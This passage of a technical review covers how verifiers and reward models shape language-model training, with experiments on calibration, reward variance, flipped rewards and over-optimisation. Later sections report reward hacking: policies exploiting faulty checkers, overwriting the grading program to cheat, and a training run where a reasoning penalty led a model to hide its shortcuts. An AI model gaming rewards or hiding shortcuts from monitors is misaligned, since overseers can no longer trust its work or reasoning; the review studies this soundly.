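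*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a result that seems to show the opposite. On one of the same benchmarks, the tests wrongly passed only 1.5% of the faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. These figures are shares of faulty programs, whereas the earlier finding concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 30% of its wrong programs. If every correct program passes, 31% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its passing programs are more likely to be correct.

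Part of this difficulty disappears in selection when the verifier gives scores. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers that Llama-3.1-70B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B gave to competition problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger policy's wrong answers. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each policy so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still accepted more of them. The reward models had given higher scores to the stronger policy's answers, whether right or wrong. Such a shift doesn't affect best-of-N, because best-of-N compares answers from the same policy.

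Selection also compares only answers to the same task, so some published AUC figures, which pool answers across tasks, overstate how well a verifier can select. Iyengar found that a verifier of software patches had an AUC of 0.79 when all tasks were pooled, but 0.75 within tasks. The pooled figure was higher because the verifier gave higher scores to patches for easier issues.

Accepting or rejecting patches at a score threshold can be worse than using no verifier. With a single attempt per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there was no other patch to submit. With two or more attempts, returning the highest-scoring patch did better than any threshold Iyengar tried.

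The best selection method also depends on the task. A score combining many weak verifiers picked correct answers to competition problems 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when Iyengar used language models as judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same score picked correct answers about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

### Asking the verifier again

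Averaging several verdicts can raise the ceiling only if the verifier's mistakes vary from one verdict to the next. Iyengar shows that a majority vote over repeated verdicts lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

Both outcomes occurred with a pool of eight judges. The table compares one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine calls.

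| Questions | Change in wrong answers accepted | Change in correct answers accepted | Effect on best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | × 1.05 | × 1.03 | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points |
| GPQA | × 0.75 | × 1.07 | +1.2 points with 4 samples, +4.8 with 64 |

On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly confirmed the mistakes. On GPQA, the judges' errors overlapped less, and voting removed some of them.

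*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same limit for models that rank 128 of their own solutions. More computation made the rankings more stable, but wrong solutions still outscored correct ones. The paper estimates that 91–99% of the ranking error would be of this persistent kind as computation grows. A developer whose verifier has reached this point needs a different verifier or kind of check more than extra calls to the same verifier.

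### Training uses every score

In one idealised case, training has the same accuracy limit as selection. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, and training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the one given by rejection sampling. If the starting policy is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the trained policy would be right two-thirds of the time.

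Real training doesn't move straight to this limit. It takes many small steps, each based on the scores of a few sampled answers, and it often uses the raw scores instead of a pass or fail. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that two verifiers that perform about equally well in selection can give very different results in training. Their verifiers read the full record of a coding agent's work on a software issue and estimate the probability that the agent resolved it. Choosing among 32 attempts, verifier A raised the share of issues resolved by 4.7 percentage points and verifier B by 4.5. When used as the reward in training, A produced steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

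A and B did differ on other measures. A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones. This hardly affected selection, which only requires that a successful attempt get the highest score, but in training every such error pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

The experiment is a single pair, and the two verifiers differed in more than their measured quality:

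| Verifier | Training examples | Successes to failures | Agents that made the attempts | Sources of issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 2:1 | Several, including the policy's own family | Several |
| B | 20,000 | 1:4 | Only models from outside that family | One |

AUC and calibration both differed between A and B, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered, or whether something else about the data did. A policy trained with another verifier, which was poorly calibrated and had only 5,000 training examples, also did badly. It solved 15.0% of tasks on Terminal Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, compared with 31.3% for a policy trained with the final SWE-RM model. This makes it less likely that the difference between A and B was an accident, but the amount of verifier training data differed here too.

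Shum and colleagues also argue for calibration on theoretical grounds, but their argument doesn't hold in general. They claim that if a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success, training on the scores gives the same average update as training on the true outcomes. Suppose every attempt got the same score, equal to the policy's success rate. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the policy would learn nothing from them. Halving every score ruins calibration but leaves each answer's GRPO advantage unchanged. The damaging errors are those that change the order or relative spacing of scores for the same task. The AUC gap therefore probably explains the collapse better, although Shum and colleagues calculated it over all tasks together, and the gap within tasks may be larger or smaller.

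### How much training data, and in what balance

Shum and colleagues then varied the amount of training data for the verifier. With fewer than about 5,000 examples, choosing among more attempts could lower the success rate, because a poorly trained verifier can choose wrongly by overrating a single failed attempt. With more than 20,000 examples, choosing among more attempts generally gave better results. Beyond 25,000 examples, selection improved little, but the gap between the scores of successful and failed attempts kept growing, so a developer who measured only selection would have stopped collecting data too soon. Calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples and about a seventh of that with 100,000.

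The next experiment changed the proportion of successful attempts while keeping the amount of data fixed. The table gives results for the stronger of two policies, Qwen3-Coder-Max, which resolves 67.0% of issues in a single attempt.

| Successes to failures | AUC | Calibration error | Issues resolved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
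| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Shum and colleagues chose a mix of two successes for every failure, which gave the best AUC and calibration for both policies. The mix barely affected selection, though 1:4 did slightly better for this policy.

The calibration results may reflect the ratio of successes to failures in the training data rather than the quality of the verifier. A verifier trained on one success for every eight failures underrates a policy that succeeds two times in three, because success was rare in its training data. The 2:1 mix matches this policy's success rate, so a verifier trained on it would probably be less well calibrated for a policy that succeeds one time in ten. The differences in AUC are much smaller, which suggests that the ratio mainly moved the scores up or down. The ratio alone probably doesn't explain why B's training collapsed.

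The final model helped with both selection and training. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. As a reward for training a smaller policy, it worked best combined with software tests, reaching 54.8% compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With the reward model's scores alone, the policy improved faster at first but ended up weaker. The combined reward is the model's score, plus 1 if the attempt passes the tests, so the policy still gets some guidance when all its attempts pass or all fail.

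### The same ranking with different spreads

AUC and pairwise accuracy depend only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the distances between them matter as well. Suppose two reward models put four answers in the same, correct order:

| Answer | Reward, wide model | Reward, narrow model | GRPO advantage, wide | GRPO advantage, narrow |
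|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.90 | 0.52 | +1.37 | +1.26 |
| Good | 0.60 | 0.51 | +0.34 | +0.63 |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.34 | −0.63 |
| Worst | 0.10 | 0.48 | −1.37 | −1.26 |

The wide and narrow reward models would choose the same answer in best-of-N. A basic training method compares each reward with the average of the others, so the best answer is reinforced with a weight of 0.53 under the wide model and 0.027 under the narrow one. Updates from the narrow model are about a twentieth as large as those from the wide model, so the policy learns slowly even though the narrow model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

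Razin and colleagues measure spread by reward variance, the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean over answers the policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

The variances in the table differ by a factor of 340, so this lower bound is about seven times as long for the narrow model. Low variance also prevents the gradient from growing rapidly, so training doesn't speed up quickly after its slow start.

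A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly. It might give nearly equal rewards to the answers the policy usually writes, and clearly different rewards only to answers the policy almost never writes. A reward model that gets nearly all comparisons wrong can train the policy faster if it gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others. The proof of this contrast uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer.

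To test whether this happens in practice, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several rewards. They used an existing reward model in place of true human preferences, so they could measure real progress. They also made a compressed version of this true reward, which ranked every pair correctly but kept the scores close together. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

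| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned only from other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

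The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even the uncompressed true reward improved it less than one of the learned reward models did. After one pass, real improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations rest on only a few rewards, and one was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation shouldn't be read as a general rule.

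Accuracy became more important later in training. With the learned reward models, real improvement levelled off sooner and could reverse if training continued. Accurate rewards also produced the same improvement with less change to the policy. A wide spread of rewards mainly makes improvement faster, which matters because developers often train on preferences for only a few passes.

These experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by the spread. GRPO does divide by the spread, as part of group normalisation, and in the table it gives the wide and narrow models advantages of similar size. A reward model that only squeezes its scores together is therefore much less of a handicap under GRPO. The problem returns with Dr. GRPO, a variant that, as Gupta and Joshi note, leaves out the division.

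Dividing by the spread can't recover distinctions that are missing from the reward model's scores. If the scores differ only by noise, GRPO enlarges the noise, so four equally good answers scored 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499 would produce advantages as large as those for a real difference in quality. Dividing by the spread also doesn't restore the proper spacing when a judge gives several answers a reward close to 1, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

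### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Researchers observed the weak link between accuracy and training results before they had a theory to explain it. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trained, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, also from 2024, reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than highly accurate ones. Variance and the match between reward model and policy are possible explanations, though neither study was designed to test them.

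Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it works for selection and training. The scores correlated closely with results from best-of-N selection. They were less reliable for predicting results from training with proximal policy optimisation, where it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of just downloading the top-scoring model.

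Razin and colleagues also trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama families with four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the original RewardBench, and found that no single reward model was best for every policy. The one that scored 65.4 gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest real improvement. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score can't capture how the best choice depends on the policy.

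Gupta and Joshi collect similar cases from training on tasks with checkable answers. In one, xVerify, a trained model that compares a response with the reference answer, was far more accurate than the rule-based program Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. A likely reason, according to the same study, is that policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their final answer in the format that program accepts. Many of the correct answers that Math-Verify rejects in a fixed test are in unusual formats, which the policy can easily learn to avoid. These false negatives lower Math-Verify's accuracy on the test but do little harm in training.

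In another case, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but training with it produced better policies. The survey doesn't establish why, but a checklist written for each instruction may fit the training prompts better than RewardBench does, or it may spread the scores in a way that is more useful for training.

Accuracy still matters when the differences are large. In another study in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A fixed test can therefore rule out bad verifiers, but it is much less reliable for ranking good ones, especially when they make different kinds of errors.

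### The trained policy as the final test

If fixed tests predict training results so unreliably, a developer could judge a verifier by the policy it trains. Wan and colleagues favour this approach for robots. The policy's improvement reflects every property of the verifier that matters in training, including the spread of its scores and its errors on answers that appear only as the policy changes. SWE-RM supports their position, since only a training run showed what the difference between A and B would mean in practice.

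In their work on code verifiers, Venkatkrishna and colleagues say that the performance of a policy trained with a verifier is a noisy measure and a poor proxy for the verifier's quality. They test their verifiers on fixed lists of programs instead.

The strongest evidence against judging a verifier only by how much the policy improves comes from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of competition problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. By that measure, a verifier that gives random rewards would seem almost three-quarters as good as a perfect one. Researchers still dispute why random rewards helped. Training may have strengthened habits that the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random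 rewards, so the same verifier's score would depend on which policy it was used to train.

Training results also depend on chance. In one set of ten runs with the same judge, five collapsed and five didn't, so a developer who did only one run could have reached either conclusion about the judge. The length of training can reverse a comparison too. In one case, training on the true reward gave worse results at first than training on a learned reward, but better results later.

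The two sides are partly answering different questions. A developer choosing a reward for a particular policy, algorithm and budget wants to know how that policy will turn out, and a short training run is direct evidence of that. Someone who wants to know how well a verifier recognises correct answers, perhaps to use it with other policies or for selection, learns little from one policy's gain. Even the developer needs to compare the run with a baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points from correct rewards, but this was only 7.7 points more than it gained from random rewards, so most of the gain can't be credited to verification.

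## Training a policy against an imperfect verifier

A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers can still train a policy to be right almost every time if the verifier's mistakes are random. If it always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, the policy may learn to give answers of that kind instead.

### Random errors shrink the signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The verifier then rewards correct answers at its true positive rate, T, and wrong ones at its false positive rate, F. If r is the true verdict (1 or 0), then

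average reward = F + (T − F) × r

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. This removes the first F, because every answer gets it, and leaves the true signal multiplied by

J = T − F

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

Suppose a verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 judges the eight attempts at the fraction problem, two of which are correct.

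| | True verdicts | Verifier with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, correct answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average reward, wrong answer | 0 | 0.3 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Advantage before scaling, correct answer | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| Advantage before scaling, wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.15 |

Both advantages shrink to J, or 60%, of their true size. On average, half the answers that this verifier accepts are wrong, but training still moves in the right direction because a correct answer is three times as likely to earn the reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors raise from 0.433 to about 0.497. The final advantages are about +0.90 and −0.30, or 52% of their true size. These are averages over many groups, but in any single group a wrong answer may well earn a higher reward than a correct one.

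Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over a whole training run. If p is the policy's accuracy on a question and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, each step changes p by an amount proportional to

J × [p(1 − p)]² / σ

J is the only factor in the formula that can be negative, so its sign determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%, and the verifier's errors only slow the rise. If J is zero, accuracy stays the same on average, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. The formula also predicts slow progress on questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

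The derivation assumes small updates, freshly sampled answers and an error rate that is the same for every wrong answer. It also leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. With that penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so random errors lower final accuracy as well as slowing training. Because training is slower, a policy trained for a fixed number of steps may also end up weaker.

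### Tests with flipped rewards

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs per setting. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| J | True positive rate | False positive rate | Final accuracy |
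|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Higher values of J gave better results, and the policy got worse only when J was negative. None of the policies trained with errors matched the one trained on correct rewards, so the experiment supports the predicted direction but not the predicted endpoint. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues note that overlong answers automatically received zero reward, which may have pushed the real J lower.

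At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which the σ in the formula can explain. At an accuracy of 13%, J/σ is 1.56 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives. When most answers are wrong, accepting 70% of the wrong ones adds much more random variation to the rewards than rejecting 70% of the few correct ones. On questions that the policy usually gets right, the formula predicts that false negatives would do more harm.

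Other studies flipped rewards in different ways, with mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for entire questions. With 40% of questions reversed, J is 0.2 on average, but Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, J is zero, and the policy did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though a J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning.

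The effect of flips also depends on how they are grouped. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The random rewards that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B are another exception, since their J is zero. A policy's existing tendencies can therefore outweigh the effect of J. There is little evidence on other model families. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

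### Errors that depend on the answer

A string comparison rejects the same formats every time, and a test suite keeps passing the same faulty program, but the theory treats each verdict as an independent random draw. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic when it depends on the question and the output. A policy can learn to cause or avoid such errors, which changes the verifier's error rates during training. A false positive is exploitable when the verifier accepts a kind of wrong output that the policy can learn to produce.

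Suppose a verifier for the fraction problem accepts 14 and 7 and rejects everything else. It accepts both correct attempts and four of the six wrong ones, so J is 0.33, and the theory of random errors predicts steady progress. Training stops the policy from answering 35 or 14/11. After that, every wrong answer is a 7, so the false positive rate is 100% and J is zero. All the answers now earn the same reward, so learning stops. If the ratio of 14s to 7s is still two to four, the policy is right a third of the time.

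If the verifier also rejects 10% of correct answers at random, this plateau becomes a collapse. J starts at 0.23 and falls to −0.10 once only 14 and 7 remain. Training pushes the policy towards 7 because 7 always earns the reward, while 14 earns it only 90% of the time.

In the earlier example based on Dorner and colleagues' theorem, the policy stopped at two-thirds accuracy even though J was 0.7, because the theorem assumes that the verifier gives each answer the same verdict every time. If the errors were random, with the same rates and no penalty, accuracy would approach 100%.

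### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They added one error at a time to a correct checker and used it to train two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the unmodified checker.

| Error added to the checker | Result |
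|---|---|
| Random flips of 20% or 50% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Worse than the plateau, especially for OLMo |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

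Even very common false negatives only delayed learning, because the policies learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected almost every correct answer for being in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language identifier. Random errors also mostly just delayed learning, although Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo's final performance was lower when the checker rejected half its correct answers.

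The checker that accepted close answers failed in the same way as the one that accepts 14 and 7. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the policy had little left to learn from. Accepting close answers on only one side of the right answer halved the accepted range and lowered the initial false positive rate, but the policies ended up worse. A developer who chose between these two checkers by their initial error rates would therefore have picked the more harmful one. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors push the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

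Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" earned the reward and 0.6% when "python" did. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and made up its output, because they had no way to run it. In one example, the invented output was −33.05, while the correct answer was 79.637.

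### What makes a false positive harmful

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure a feature's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers with that feature would get from a perfect verifier. If only attempts A, C and D on the fraction problem contained a certain phrase, the phrase's conditional advantage would be the average of +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58, or +0.19. For a phrase found only in C to F, it would be −0.58.

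They then trained OLMo repeatedly, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start and on its conditional advantage:

| Phrase at the start | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Usually a plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | Becomes common, then a plateau | Fades, with little harm |

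A rare phrase that tends to appear in bad answers fades because the policy seldom produces it and the correct rewards reinforce other answers. The same false positive could therefore be harmless for one policy and ruinous for another that uses the phrase more often. The experiments used only one training run per phrase and one simple task, with errors inserted by hand. Calculating conditional advantage also requires correct verdicts, which a developer with an imperfect verifier usually lacks.

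With a correct checker on one step in ten, progress that had previously plateaued was only delayed, but the collapse slowed only slightly. Preventing collapse required a correct checker on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded, and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted all the policy's answers, so it no longer favoured any of them, and the policy learned from the correct checker alone.

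Some real errors are harder to exploit than these artificial ones. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, pass 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejects, although only about half of those programs are really wrong. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training on such tests raised the reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that wrongly accepted programs did not become more common during training in any of three model families, and became slightly rarer in one. This is possibly because each task's tests miss something different, so the policy can't learn a single way to exploit them all.

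Wrong answer keys are another kind of systematic error. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered scores over five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The policy can't cause these errors by changing its style, but the key rewards mistakes the policy already tends to make. That may be why wrong labels of this kind can matter even at 10%, although a policy can sometimes tolerate reversed rewards on 40% of questions.

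### Rules and tests

Rules that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers. They accepted 78% on a harder dataset and less than 60% on general science questions. They also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are long or can take many forms.

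These false negatives are hard for a policy to exploit, but they waste correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Xu and colleagues, who audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. When they repaired such errors, the policy's final score rose from 51.8 to 54.5. Rules can also accept wrong answers. For example, one checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

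Software tests more often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs, because they check only some of the ways a program can fail. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and expanding its tests 80-fold lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. In another audit, researchers searched for patches they knew to be wrong that still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks they sampled. Tests can also be too strict. When language models wrote the tests for software repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference patch.

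The risk is greater when the policy can change the tests. Wu and colleagues trained policies that could overwrite the program grading them. The policies' early attempts failed and they stopped trying for a while, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. One policy, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of problems. In a separate study by Khalifa and colleagues, however, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

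Formal proof checkers such as Lean have a narrower weakness. They certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person or program has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the formal statement is too weak, a policy can earn the reward by proving something trivial.

### Over-optimised reward models

A scalar reward model scores answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, and it overrates some slightly and others by a lot. Training pushes the policy towards the answers it overrates most. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it, then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the results with the large one.

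The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the large model's score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak, so over-optimisation became less severe but did not disappear.

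Policies declined similarly in later experiments with other learned rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a policy trained against a reasoning judge peaked and then lost 300 Elo points. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 71.1% to 31.2% accuracy on school problems when it was trained on a process reward model's scores. In another study, a policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model when the researchers rephrased its answers. Since rephrasing leaves the reasoning unchanged, much of that gain must have come from wording.

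Some reward models are too strict rather than too generous. With a threshold set on labelled examples, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. This may be less harmful in training than the rejection rate suggests, because a policy can't exploit false negatives to gain reward.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Generative verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi give error rates from a study that used both a language model and a rule-based checker on MATH-500. The language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. Some judges even accept answers with no content.

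Huang and colleagues tested how an imperfect verifier affects training by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a language model then judged the answers that the checker rejected. All the verifiers had access to the reference answer. As an independent measure, GPT-4o judged the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at regular intervals.

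The table compares three model verifiers. Precision and recall (the true positive rate) are measured on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected.

| Model verifier | Precision | Recall | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General 1.5B model that reasons in writing | 68% | 49% | Not exploited |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 73% | 62% | Exploited from about iteration 450 |
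| xVerify-3B, which gives a direct verdict | 90% | 78% | Not exploited |

Fine-tuning made the generative verifier more accurate on the fixed set but less reliable when used to train a policy. At around iteration 450, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy did not, and those scores later fell steeply. The policy's best score on six benchmarks was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 reached with rules alone. A policy trained with the less accurate general model as verifier reached 57.3.

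The rewards from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7% without a late collapse. Huang and colleagues call xVerify discriminative because it outputs a verdict without written reasoning. They suggest that misleading text in an answer can steer a verifier's reasoning, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features. This is plausible, but xVerify also had twice as many parameters and different training data, so the experiment doesn't establish that the lack of written reasoning kept its rewards close to GPT-4o's.

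The general model's success is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In separate tests with answers designed to mislead, it made many of the same mistakes as the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues think their policy was too weak to find these flaws, so a stronger policy might exploit the same verifier. An independent judge doesn't remove the problem either. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to measure true quality.

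### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

A verifier can also read a policy's written reasoning and penalise the policy for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. The policy can then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which such a penalty accidentally applied to a model's reasoning, and gives this as an example of why the company doesn't penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning.

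*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

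If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop would then greatly overstate the change in behaviour, because it counts words rather than shortcuts. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

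## When a model judges its own work

Developers often have one model write an answer and then judge it, which saves them from building a second model or collecting correct answers. But the same misunderstanding that leads the model to a wrong answer can also lead it to judge that answer correct.

### One misreading, two mistakes

Suppose a shop wants a function that takes 10% off orders over $100, and a model reads this as "$100 or more". The model writes the function and then three tests for it.

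| Order | Correct price | Price from the model's program | Price the model's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| $100 | $100 | $90 | $90 |
| $200 | $180 | $180 | $180 |

The wrong program passes all three tests, and a correct program would fail the second. If the model had accidentally written 1% instead of 10%, though, the third test would have caught it. Tests by a program's author check whether the program does what the author intended, so they catch slips but not a misreading of the task. The coding agents that Mohsin and colleagues studied often had this problem.

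Starting a new session before asking for the verdict doesn't remove the problem, because a model with the same weights tends to interpret the task the same way. It is better at catching its occasional mistakes than its habitual ones. If the model misreads "over $100" nine times out of ten, a fresh copy acting as judge will probably misread it about as often, and will then approve the wrong program. If the model misreads it only one time in ten, the fresh copy will usually catch the mistake.

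### Evidence of self-preference

Some early evidence that models favour their own work came from news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. For every pair of models, the two judges' average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 100%. For example, if GPT-4 is 70% confident that its summary beats GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 is 60% confident of the opposite, at least one of them is overrating its own work. Researchers can detect bias this way without human ratings, but they can't tell which model is biased.

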